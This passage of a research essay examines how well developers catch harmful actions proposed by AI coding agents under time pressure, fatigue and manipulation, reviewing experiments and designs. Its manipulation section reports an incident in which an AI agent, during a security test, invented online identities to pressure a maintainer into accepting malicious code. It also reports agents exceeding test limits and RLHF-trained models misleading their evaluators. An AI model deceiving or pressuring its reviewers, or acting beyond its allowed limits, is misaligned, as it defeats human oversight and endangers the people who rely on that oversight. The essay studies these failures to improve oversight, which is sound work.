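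A second task takes attention away without necessarily shortening the time available. A developer who writes code between prompts may have to remember what the agent was doing each time a new one appears. In the flight simulator study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people overlooked the automation's failures only when they had other work to do. Researchers can control this pressure by varying how often they interrupt people. Radović, Rieger and Manzey (2022) did this in *A global and local perspective of interruption frequency* with 150 people searching simulated medical images.

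Because of these differences, findings about one kind of pressure may not apply to another. A shorter prompt might help a developer facing a ten-second deadline but not one who earns more by not reading it.

### Plotting accuracy against time

People who answer faster usually make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Accuracy typically rises steeply at first and then levels off. In Lijo's search model, a developer with an 80% chance of finding the harm in a full command within 30 seconds has this chance of finding it within t seconds:

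1 − 0.2^(t/30)

Suppose a designer replaces the command with a short summary. Developers find the harm in five seconds on average if the summary mentions it, but 30% of summaries leave it out. The chance of finding the harm within t seconds is then 0.7 × (1 − e^(−t/5)).

| Deadline | Catch rate with full command | Catch rate with summary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 24% | 44% |
| 10 seconds | 42% | 61% |
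| 20 seconds | 66% | 69% |
| 30 seconds | 80% | 70% |
| 60 seconds | 96% | 70% |

A study with a ten-second limit would find the summary better, one with a 60-second limit would find the full command better, and one with a 20-second limit would find little difference. The result of comparing a "hurried" group with an "unhurried" one also depends on the limits chosen. With the full command, cutting the limit from two minutes to one lowers the catch rate by only four percentage points, while cutting it from 20 seconds to ten lowers it by 24. Researchers should therefore test four or five deadlines, including one so long that hardly anyone needs all of it.

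Researchers should also plot sensitivity (d′) and criterion at each deadline, because a hurried developer may approve more requests of every kind. The horizontal axis should show the average time people took under each deadline. Sorting individual answers by speed would be misleading, since people spend longer on difficult requests and may still get them wrong.

In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017), 80 students judged whether 200 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Only 15 pairs showed different people. An on-screen gauge showed whether students were on course to finish each block of 40 pairs in time, with targets that averaged 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair. Sensitivity was lower at four and two seconds than at ten. In a second experiment with 60 other students, sensitivity fell when the target dropped from six seconds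 to four, and students also became more inclined to call two faces the same.

Accuracy fell modestly, by about five to seven percentage points. Students took only about three seconds per pair even when the target was eight, so the more lenient targets hardly constrained them. In an earlier study, *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016), the point at which accuracy began to fall varied from eight seconds to two, so a researcher who picked a single limit in advance could easily have missed the drop.

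Fysh and Bindemann could also separate the effect of time pressure from that of time on task, because the time targets got stricter for some students and more lenient for others. In the first experiment, students detected 74% of the mismatched pairs in the first block but 53% in the last, whichever order of targets they had. Their criterion shifted, with no significant loss of sensitivity. If the targets had got stricter for everyone, Fysh and Bindemann could have mistaken this decline for an effect of time pressure.

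### Skipping checks or reading less well

A deadline can lower the catch rate by changing a reviewer's strategy or by making each check less accurate. Suppose an agent asks to run scripts, and developers catch 20% of the harmful ones without opening them.

| | Scripts opened | Harm caught in opened scripts | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 80% | 90% | 76% |
| Deadline, developers skip checks | 40% | 90% | 48% |
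| Deadline, developers read less well | 80% | 55% | 48% |

Researchers cannot tell the last two rows apart from the catch rate, but they can from a log of which scripts developers opened. Opening scripts automatically would help developers who skip checks, while those who open the scripts but read them less well need more time or clearer scripts.

Even with the log, researchers could overestimate how accurately hurried developers read scripts, because those developers may open only the ones that already look suspicious. To check for this, researchers could show randomly chosen scripts already open and compare how often hurried and unhurried developers catch the harm in them.

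In their luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues recorded what participants checked by covering each X-ray image and letting them move a small window over it. Participants with five seconds per image detected weapons less well than those with ten, and they uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon. The smaller uncovered area doesn't by itself show that they changed strategy, because someone who searches the same way for half as long will also uncover less. It would be better evidence of a changed strategy if participants answered with time to spare and much of the bag still covered.

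The analysis also left out three of the original 48 participants, all of whom had the five-second limit. In the second half of the experiment, they had either not answered or answered without uncovering anything. Leaving them out makes sense if they had given up on the task, but answering without looking is also the most extreme way to skip checks, so a study of reviewers should include such people in its main analysis.

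### Checking that people felt hurried

If a deadline has no effect on the catch rate, participants may have coped well with the pressure or may not have felt any. To find out which, researchers can ask them to rate how hurried they felt, using the time-pressure item from the NASA Task Load Index. They should also check whether participants answered faster and how often time ran out, because a visible countdown can make people feel rushed without changing how long they take.

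Time pressure can speed people up even without a strict cutoff. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following written rules. A 60-second timer turned orange, then red, and then counted below zero, but people could still answer. In a small group without AI help, the average time per puzzle fell from 63 seconds to 41 when timers were visible, while accuracy stayed at just under 60%, so these people had apparently been taking more time than they needed.

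Swaroop and colleagues first alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers for 159 people. After a timed block, participants kept up a similar pace in the untimed ones, which made the untimed blocks a poor control condition. Researchers should usually assign each person to one level of time pressure for the whole session.

The same limit may also rush a slow reader but not a fast one. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes studies that instead base each person's limit on how fast they work without a deadline. For the developer, the limit could be half their usual time for each type of request.

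### AI advice under a deadline

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology study, tested whether hurried experts are more likely to follow wrong advice. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test.

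Experts abandoned a correct first judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

The study did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases. Even if all 38 cases were independent, the gap of 8.4 points would have a standard error of about six points, so it could easily be due to chance. The equal counts are also weak evidence that pressure made no difference, since the data are compatible with an increase of about four percentage points in the error rate.

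There is better evidence that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI. Their reliance averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), and the difference was statistically significant. Greater reliance would make wrong advice more damaging but good advice more useful. Correct advice led experts to fix a wrong judgment 29 times, and their estimates were on average closer to the truth with the AI than without it.

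The researchers note that time pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. Their result therefore concerns a deadline for each item and may not hold for a quota.

*Offloading Score* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary programming, in which people built web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four, with 20 participants in each group. Its purpose was to validate a new measure of reliance, on the assumption that time pressure makes people rely more on AI. A higher score in the one-hour group would support the measure only if that assumption were true, so the experiment does not independently test whether time pressure increases reliance.

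Hua and colleagues had 129 people compare pairs of faces that disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change theirs. They changed it on 14.8% of trials with ten seconds of viewing and 17.7% with two. Part of this increase could have come from first answers being less accurate with two seconds of viewing, which gave participants more occasions to disagree with the system.

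When the system was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 44% of its initial level in the two-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors per condition. Participants also had unlimited time to consider the advice after the faces disappeared, so the experiment tested decisions based on a brief look rather than decisions made quickly.

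Swaroop and colleagues found a clearer effect in a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without timers. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding were significantly more likely to follow wrong or second-best advice when timers were visible. About 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so the researchers had far more chances to observe people following bad advice than Hua and colleagues did. In the timed condition, people who had to answer before seeing the advice followed flawed recommendations less often but took longer.

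*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that hurried people can do better by following a highly reliable aid that they would otherwise ignore, although the benefit may be limited to targets that are hard to find. But a coding agent that proposes a harmful action is in effect advising the developer to approve it, so relying more on that advice can only reduce the share of harmful actions the developer catches. An accurate, independent safety check could still help a hurried developer.

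### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company announced a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from before and after the announcement. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

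The target applied to people writing code, but it also put pressure on reviewers. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

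Some of this decline resulted from the company's decision, late in the period, to send pull requests through automated review and approval. The figures also do not measure how long reviewers spent reading. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or closure, but that time includes waiting.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. He and colleagues interpret this, along with other measures, as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that many defects don't lead to reverts.

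This measure counts the changes that undo earlier work, not the share of changes that someone later undoes. He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but this does not show whether other people had to revert them. When output is growing quickly, this month's reverts may also undo work from a month with far fewer changes, which makes the share of reverts look too low.

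A more basic problem is that people can revert only the defects they notice. Suppose a company merges 100 changes, four of them defective, and later notices and reverts two. After output doubles, it merges 200 changes, 16 of them defective, but notices and reverts only four. The revert rate is 2% in both periods, although the share of changes with defects has doubled and the number of undetected defects has risen from two to 12.

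Developers may also repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He et al. estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level raised the number of bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones. Developers who wrote AI-labelled pull requests were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature, after adjusting for how often they did each after other pull requests. This comparison is mildly reassuring, but it leaves out fixes by other people and defects that nobody has found. Reverting code also cannot undo some harms, such as a leak of customer records.

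For a better test, researchers could take random samples of changes merged before and after the target, hide their dates, and have experts inspect them without a deadline. The results would give an estimate of how many defects got past review. Researchers would also need to know how many defects reviewers had stopped in order to calculate a catch rate. Without that rate, they couldn't tell whether an increase in missed defects came from worse reviewing or from worse code written by developers or their AI tools.

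## Manipulation by the agent or its surroundings

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given several AI models internet access while testing how well they could solve a computer-security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

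Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. Agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten came from the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes similar behaviour by an OpenAI model, but only in simulations.

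The maintainer was reviewing an agent's work, knowingly or not. One refusal shows that a reviewer can withstand such pressure, but not how often reviewers do. It also doesn't show whether the pressure had any effect, since nobody knows how the maintainer would have judged the same code without it. Researchers can measure that effect only by showing the same action to some reviewers with the pressure and to others without it.

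### Persuasion, deception, coercion and mistakes

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, which the other person is free to weigh. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning by misrepresenting information or exploiting mental shortcuts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief. Coercion is separate because it takes options away. An honest error may leave the reviewer with the same false belief as deception, but it involves no intent to mislead.

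The developer's request to upload customer records could involve any of these.

| Kind of influence | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Names the outside address and gives true reasons for the upload |
| Deception | Calls the upload a routine backup despite having evidence that it is not |
| Manipulation without a false statement | Plays on the developer's guilt about holding up colleagues |
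| Coercion | Stops all other work until the developer approves |
| Honest error | Calls the upload a backup after misreading the address |

The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to an AI agent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning therefore does not establish what it intended.

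Researchers who study reviewers can avoid this problem by writing the agent's accounts themselves, because the word "backup" looks the same to a developer whether the agent lied or made a mistake. The difference between lies and mistakes matters more over a long session. An agent that makes honest errors will sometimes misdescribe a harmless command, and a developer who notices may start checking its descriptions. An agent that misleads people to reach a goal could describe 196 harmless requests accurately and give the developer no such warning.

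### One action, three accounts

The basic experiment keeps the action fixed and varies only its description. For each harmful command, researchers randomly assign each developer to see the command alone, with an accurate description, or with a misleading one. The command is visible in all three conditions, so a careful developer can check any description against it. The accurate and misleading descriptions should match in length and style.

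Suppose developers catch 60% of harmful commands with no account, 85% with an accurate one and 40% with a misleading one. The misleading account lowers the catch rate by 20 percentage points, and the accurate one raises it by 25. A researcher who compared only the two accounts would find a gap of 45 points and might attribute all of it to manipulation.

Designers can also use the condition without an account to decide whether to show the agent's accounts. If a share q of harmful requests comes with a misleading account, the average catch rate is 85 − 45q percent, which drops below the 60% rate without an account once q exceeds about 56%. An agent that makes occasional honest errors would stay far below that share, so its accounts would help on balance, but an agent that disguises harmful actions could easily exceed it. This is only a rough guide, because developers would trust the accounts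 less if they had caught several false ones.

The catch rate may also fall simply because a reassuring description makes developers approve more of everything. Researchers therefore have to attach the same three kinds of account to harmless commands. For example, a misleading account might misstate what is in a temporary folder that the agent may safely delete. The table shows two ways a misleading account could lower the catch rate from 60% to 40%.

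| | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Misleading account, more approval of everything | 40% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Misleading account, less discernment | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |

If developers approve more commands overall, harmful and harmless alike, drier descriptions might fix the problem. If they have become worse at telling the two apart, they need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a destination address that the software reads directly from the command.

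If 100 developers each reviewed four harmful requests, each kind of account would accompany about 133 of the 400 decisions. That is enough to detect a fall from 60% to 40%, which takes roughly 94 decisions per account, but too few to detect a fall from 60% to 50%, which takes about 384. Each developer should see a given command only once, with the accounts rotated across developers, because someone who had read the accurate account would recognise the misleading one.

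After the session but before explaining the deception, researchers can show developers a few of the commands they approved and ask what each one does. A developer who repeats the false description probably believed it, while one who describes the harm correctly must have approved the command for another reason, such as pressure or a different view of the risks. Records of what each developer opened would also show whether they relied on the description instead of checking.

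This design does not separate manipulation from automation bias, since a developer who accepts everything the agent writes will also accept false accounts. If accurate accounts reduce checking as much as misleading ones, that would suggest general reliance on the agent. Researchers could test whether pressure has an additional effect by comparing a plainly worded false account with one that contains the same false claim plus pressure to approve. They could test pressure from the agent's surroundings by randomly varying whether messages from apparent colleagues support the request.

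### True reasons for a bad action

An agent's account can be honest and still lead a reviewer to approve something harmful. Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder of a colleague's work. It truthfully explains that the disk is nearly full, that the folder is the largest on it, and that nobody has opened it for a year, but it doesn't mention that the folder holds the only copy.

A rule that agents must tell the truth would not prevent the loss. If the agent has found that there is no other copy and doesn't mention it, the account is deceptive even though every sentence is true. If the agent mentions it and still argues well for deletion, the account is rational persuasion in favour of a bad action.

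This possibility is worth testing separately because facts can be very persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political opinions in which the amount of factual information in an AI's replies affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did.

Experts should agree that an action is harmful before anyone writes an account of it. Researchers would then write two accounts with the same complete facts, one neutral and one arguing for approval. If reviewers caught the harmful action less often when they read the argument, that would mean persuasion can weaken review without any falsehood or omission. The researchers should also argue for harmless actions, because a good argument may rightly reduce false refusals.

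Some experts who read the argument with unlimited time might change their minds about the action. If many did, the label "harmful" would be in doubt, and developers who approved the action would not clearly have made a mistake. Researchers should therefore have a separate group of experts judge each action after reading the argument, and drop any action the experts disagree on. The remaining actions would be ones where the argument persuades only people who lack the time to examine it.

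### Models trained on human approval

Companies commonly train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of, or that a program predicts they would approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch. They found that a model can become more misleading without any instruction to mislead.

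Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes per answer, and ten students with Python experience judged programs, with ten minutes per program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. None of the participants knew whether the work they judged came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their work more often. In one of the reading experiments, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, people approved 41.0% of the answers before training and 65.1% after, an increase of 24.1 percentage points. For wrong programs, the approval rate rose by 18.3 points.

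Wen and colleagues' overall figures also allow a rough test of whether the students had simply become more lenient. Approvals of programs rose by 14.3 points and mistaken judgments by 14.4 points. Approving more correct programs would have reduced mistakes, and the share of correct programs barely changed, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. General leniency cannot account for this, because it would also have raised approvals of correct programs. The students had become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

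The two versions of a model wrote different answers, so the experiment did not hold the agent's actions fixed. The trained version's errors may have been subtler, or it may have presented equally obvious errors more convincingly. Both are a problem for a person who must judge finished work, but only more convincing presentation counts as manipulation, and a better description of the program would not expose a subtler bug. The models were also small by current standards, and the reward for programs came from passing two simple tests, a stand-in for human approval.

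The result gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' prediction that training on tired users' approval will favour summaries that read smoothly. But Wen and colleagues did not study tired users or permission prompts, so the prediction still needs a direct test.

### Agents with a hidden goal

Two later experiments studied intended manipulation by giving an AI a hidden goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had the hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

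Participants imagined themselves in three situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, exchanged at least ten messages with the agent, and then rated the options again. The table gives the share of cases in which people moved to a harmful option.

| Decisions | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
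|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for two of the agents (35.8% and 62.3%), but the effect size Sabour and colleagues report matches the table.

For financial decisions, the hidden goal raised the share by about 33 percentage points. The share measures changed preferences more than worsened judgment, because it includes people who moved from one harmful option to another. The increase is still much too large to be due to chance, even if each person's three decisions count as one.

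The list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. This suggests that the hidden goal caused most of the harm, but general reliance on the AI could also explain the result. People talking to the neutral agent moved towards the good option in 31.7% of financial decisions, compared with about 5% with the other agents. Participants tended to follow their agent's advice, whether it was good or bad. They had little else to go on, since the products were invented and had no brand names.

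Few participants noticed anything wrong. In the financial tasks, 86.8% of those whose agent had only a hidden goal found it helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. When the agent also had the tactics, 28.9% mentioned such signs. More elaborate manipulation may therefore be easier to detect without being more effective.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave their opinion again. They could also act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

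A third of the participants read a set of static cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

| Topic | Beliefs | Commitment without money | Money |
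|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI changed more than cards | AI changed more than cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | AI changed more than cards | No clear difference | AI changed more than cards |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On health topics, the model told to manipulate reversed more people's opinions than the cards did, but the model given only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing opinions.

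The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a conversation with a static argument and don't measure how much either changed people's minds compared with balanced information. Akbulut and colleagues also note that the health cards were unusually persuasive, which would make the AI look weaker on that topic. A study of permission prompts would have the same problem if its "no account" condition included a reassuring label.

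The frequency of manipulative cues poorly predicted how much people changed. In the policy experiments, another language model rated the conversations and detected such cues in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal, yet the two were about equally effective. Some kinds of cue were associated with more change of belief, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. These correlations don't establish cause, since the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

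Counting manipulative phrases in an agent's messages therefore shows a company how the agent behaves, but not how much harm the reviewers let through. Akbulut and colleagues argue that the phrases matter in themselves, because trying to bypass a person's reasoning is wrong even if it fails. But measuring the quality of review requires the catch rate, because only that can show whether the attempt succeeded.

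Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. A company that tests its prompts on reviewers in only one country could easily misjudge how the prompts affect reviewers elsewhere.

### Manipulative web pages

An agent can also pass on manipulation it encounters in its surroundings. Many websites use "dark patterns", designs such as a pre-ticked box for data sharing that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can protect themselves by supervising an agent that browses for them.

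The 22 participants each did eight short tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. Every task used a mock website with one of 16 dark patterns. When supervising, participants watched a recording of the agent and could let it continue or, if they disagreed with it, skip the rest of the task.

In Tang and colleagues' detailed results, supervisors were less likely to fall for the manipulation than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks and more likely in two. In the other four, nobody in either group fell for it. Tang and colleagues nevertheless write that supervisors were less likely to fall for it in 14 tasks. Each rate comes from only about ten or twelve people, so one person can change it by eight to ten percentage points.

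Much of the supervisors' success may also be due to the agent. In an earlier test with no supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and paused to ask the user about the other five. A supervisor who let the recording run would have done well on those 11 without noticing anything. The other five tasks are a better test of human judgment. On these, the avoidance rate averaged 54% for supervisors and 33% for people working alone, but supervisors did worse on one of the five.

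Supervisors succeeded partly by ending tasks early when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, so they could avoid the manipulation without recognising it. They reported noticing a dark pattern slightly less often than people working alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

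Every website in the study by Tang and colleagues had a dark pattern, so they could not measure false refusals, where a supervisor stops a task on a harmless page. Supervisors may have been better at telling good pages from bad, or simply quicker to stop. A follow-up could show the same agent actions on two versions of each page, one with the dark pattern and one without. It should also include actions where the agent falls for the manipulation, because supervisors need to catch those.

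### From shoppers to trained reviewers

None of these experiments tested professional reviewers on an agent's permission prompts. There are reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller effect on reviewers than on shoppers, so the size of the effect on shoppers is a poor guide.

A developer reviewing an agent's actions can check its claims by opening a script or looking at a destination address, but someone choosing between invented fitness trackers cannot. Many of the consumer decisions also had no right answer, and people may be easier to sway on a preference than on a fact. On the other hand, a reviewer who gets a prompt every 36 seconds has less time to think than someone in a long conversation about one decision. The agent's record of accurate descriptions may also make a single false one more believable.

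Training reviewers probably helps, but there is little reason to think it makes them immune to manipulation. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study followed wrong advice about half as often as the public, but they gave more weight to advice when the researchers described its source as extensively tested. The students in Wen and colleagues' study are a closer comparison, since they could program, run tests and earn more by being right. They still approved more wrong programs after the model was trained. However, there were only ten students, and they were not professionals.

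The consumer experiments are more useful for deciding what to measure. They suggest including an agent with a hidden goal but no special tactics, since the tactics added little, and measuring decisions separately from the agent's use of manipulative language. To measure how much training protects reviewers, researchers could give novices and experienced reviewers the same commands with the same three accounts. Experience protects against manipulation only if the misleading account lowers experts' catch rate by less than it lowers novices'. If experts only had a higher catch rate in every condition, that would show they know more without showing that they are harder to mislead.

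Manipulation may also become more effective as other aspects of review get worse. Suppose that in the first half hour, developers catch 80% of harmful commands when the agent describes them accurately and 60% when its description is misleading. In the last half hour, they catch 75% and 35%. The gap has grown from 20 points to 40, so developers have come to depend more on what the agent tells them. Detecting this change would take about 320 developers, each reviewing one harmful command at the start and one at the end.

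Both fatigue and growing trust in the agent could widen the gap. A rest before the last half hour would help distinguish the two. It should narrow the gap if developers were too tired to check, but have little effect if they had come to trust the agent.

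## Whether laboratory results hold in real work

In most experiments on reviewers, participants judge unfamiliar material for an hour or two and have little to lose if they are wrong. Whether developers at work would behave the same way depends on the study's ecological validity, which is how closely its participants, tasks, stakes and duration match the work researchers want to describe.

Internal validity concerns cause, such as whether a deadline lowered the catch rate. A randomised experiment with students and a simulated agent can have high internal validity but low ecological validity. A company's logs usually have the opposite strengths, since they record real work but rarely show what caused a change. Even a study with both kinds of validity may not generalise to other populations. For example, a study of 100 senior engineers at a bank answering an agent's requests in their own projects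 may be a poor guide to how novices would respond.

### Brunswik's cues and situations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity", used it more narrowly to mean the correlation between a cue that people can perceive and the thing they are trying to judge. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of guessing someone's age. Grey hair has some ecological validity as a cue if it tends to go with age, whether or not the observer uses it.

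The older meaning points to a problem that remains even with realistic screens and real developers. If every harmful command in an experiment deletes something and no harmless command does, deletion is a perfect cue, and participants who notice this will catch every harmful command. At work, agents delete temporary files all day, so deletion is a weak cue, and the experiment's catch rate would greatly overstate how many harmful commands reviewers catch there.

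Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which researchers sample situations as carefully as they sample people. *Keep it real* recounts that he accused psychologists of a double standard because they sampled participants to generalise but picked tasks by hand. A study of permission prompts that used representative design would draw its harmless requests at random from logs of real sessions and its harmful ones from records of real incidents.

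In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) object that researchers now use "ecological validity" loosely, often to dismiss an experiment without saying what is wrong with it. Thorndike made a similar objection in the late 19th century, when Mills called his experiments on cats in puzzle boxes unnatural and he replied that Mills had not named anything unfit about the boxes. Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world". For reviewers of AI agents, that means specifying who reviews, whose project it is, what the consequences of a mistake are, how long the work lasts, how errors arise, and whether reviewers know that someone is observing them.

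### Experts and crowdworkers

The 2025 survey of explainable-AI studies suggests that laboratory experiments exaggerate automation bias because they recruit the wrong people.

| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, unfamiliar task | 5 | 0 |
| Experts, task unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts, task like their own work | 3, with weaker evidence | 4 |

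The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* attributes the difference to crowdworkers earning more by finishing quickly and having no stake in the answer. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak. The survey reports that nine studies found the bias, but its groups add up to ten, and its list of nine includes one study twice. Even if the table is right, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

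The groups also differed in pay, familiarity and type of task, as well as expertise. These all changed together, so we cannot tell from the survey which of them mattered. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict future events, such as whether someone would reoffend, which is harder to check than a diagnosis. A small study may also miss a bias that exists. A stronger test would give experts and crowdworkers the same task for the same pay, then give the experts a second task from outside their field.

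Expertise does not remove the bias. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* showed it in about 7% of assisted judgments, even on their own kind of task, and an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

Relying less on AI does not necessarily improve judgment. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research finding that professional forecasters were less accurate because they gave algorithms less weight than laypeople did, and a study finding that experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. Experts may therefore differ from crowdworkers in criterion, sensitivity (d′) or both, and counting the studies that found automation bias cannot show which.

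### Ownership and stakes

The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment worked in a test environment, not on their own code. Interviews suggest that this difference affects how carefully people review. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. Another, who built prototypes, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Working with throwaway code in an experiment is probably more like prototyping, so the results may understate how carefully people review work they are responsible for.

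*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source projects accepted code written with AI faster, and with less scrutiny, when it came from outsiders than when it came from core members. For code written without AI, outsiders waited longer than core members. The outsiders may have used AI for smaller or simpler changes, so the pattern does not establish that reviewers were careless. It does suggest that ownership can affect the person who runs an agent differently from the person who reviews the resulting code.

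Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. This may be because their employers had other safeguards, or because they answered more candidly. The survey recorded what people said they did, so it cannot show that high stakes cause careless approval, but it is a good reason not to assume that high stakes prevent it.

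Wu and colleagues also found that developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were about as likely as other developers to approve its actions without close review. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. An experiment in which people inspect finished code may therefore be a poor guide to how the same people answer permission prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

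### Six months with changing tools

A short study can miss a decline because people are still learning, as participants were in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Longer studies are hard to interpret because the tools change. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, gave professional software engineers two questionnaires six months apart. Of the 158 eligible participants in the first round, 95 completed both. By the second round, 82% of those 95 had changed their combination of AI tools, and the average number of tools per person had risen from 1.9 to 2.9. If the engineers had caught a smaller share of the AI's errors over the same period, researchers could not easily have told whether the engineers had changed or the errors had become harder to spot.

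Participants also reported that their time had shifted from creating software towards checking it. The people who dropped out resembled those who stayed in experience, role and four other characteristics, which is reassuring, but Vella and Blincoe did not measure anyone's reviewing. Because the work can change during a study, researchers who want to follow catch rates for months should keep a fixed set of test requests and present some of them at each stage, alongside requests from whatever agent people are using by then.

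### Mistakes that an agent made by itself

Researchers usually write the errors used in their experiments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* instead used mistakes that Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, made on its own. The paper describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

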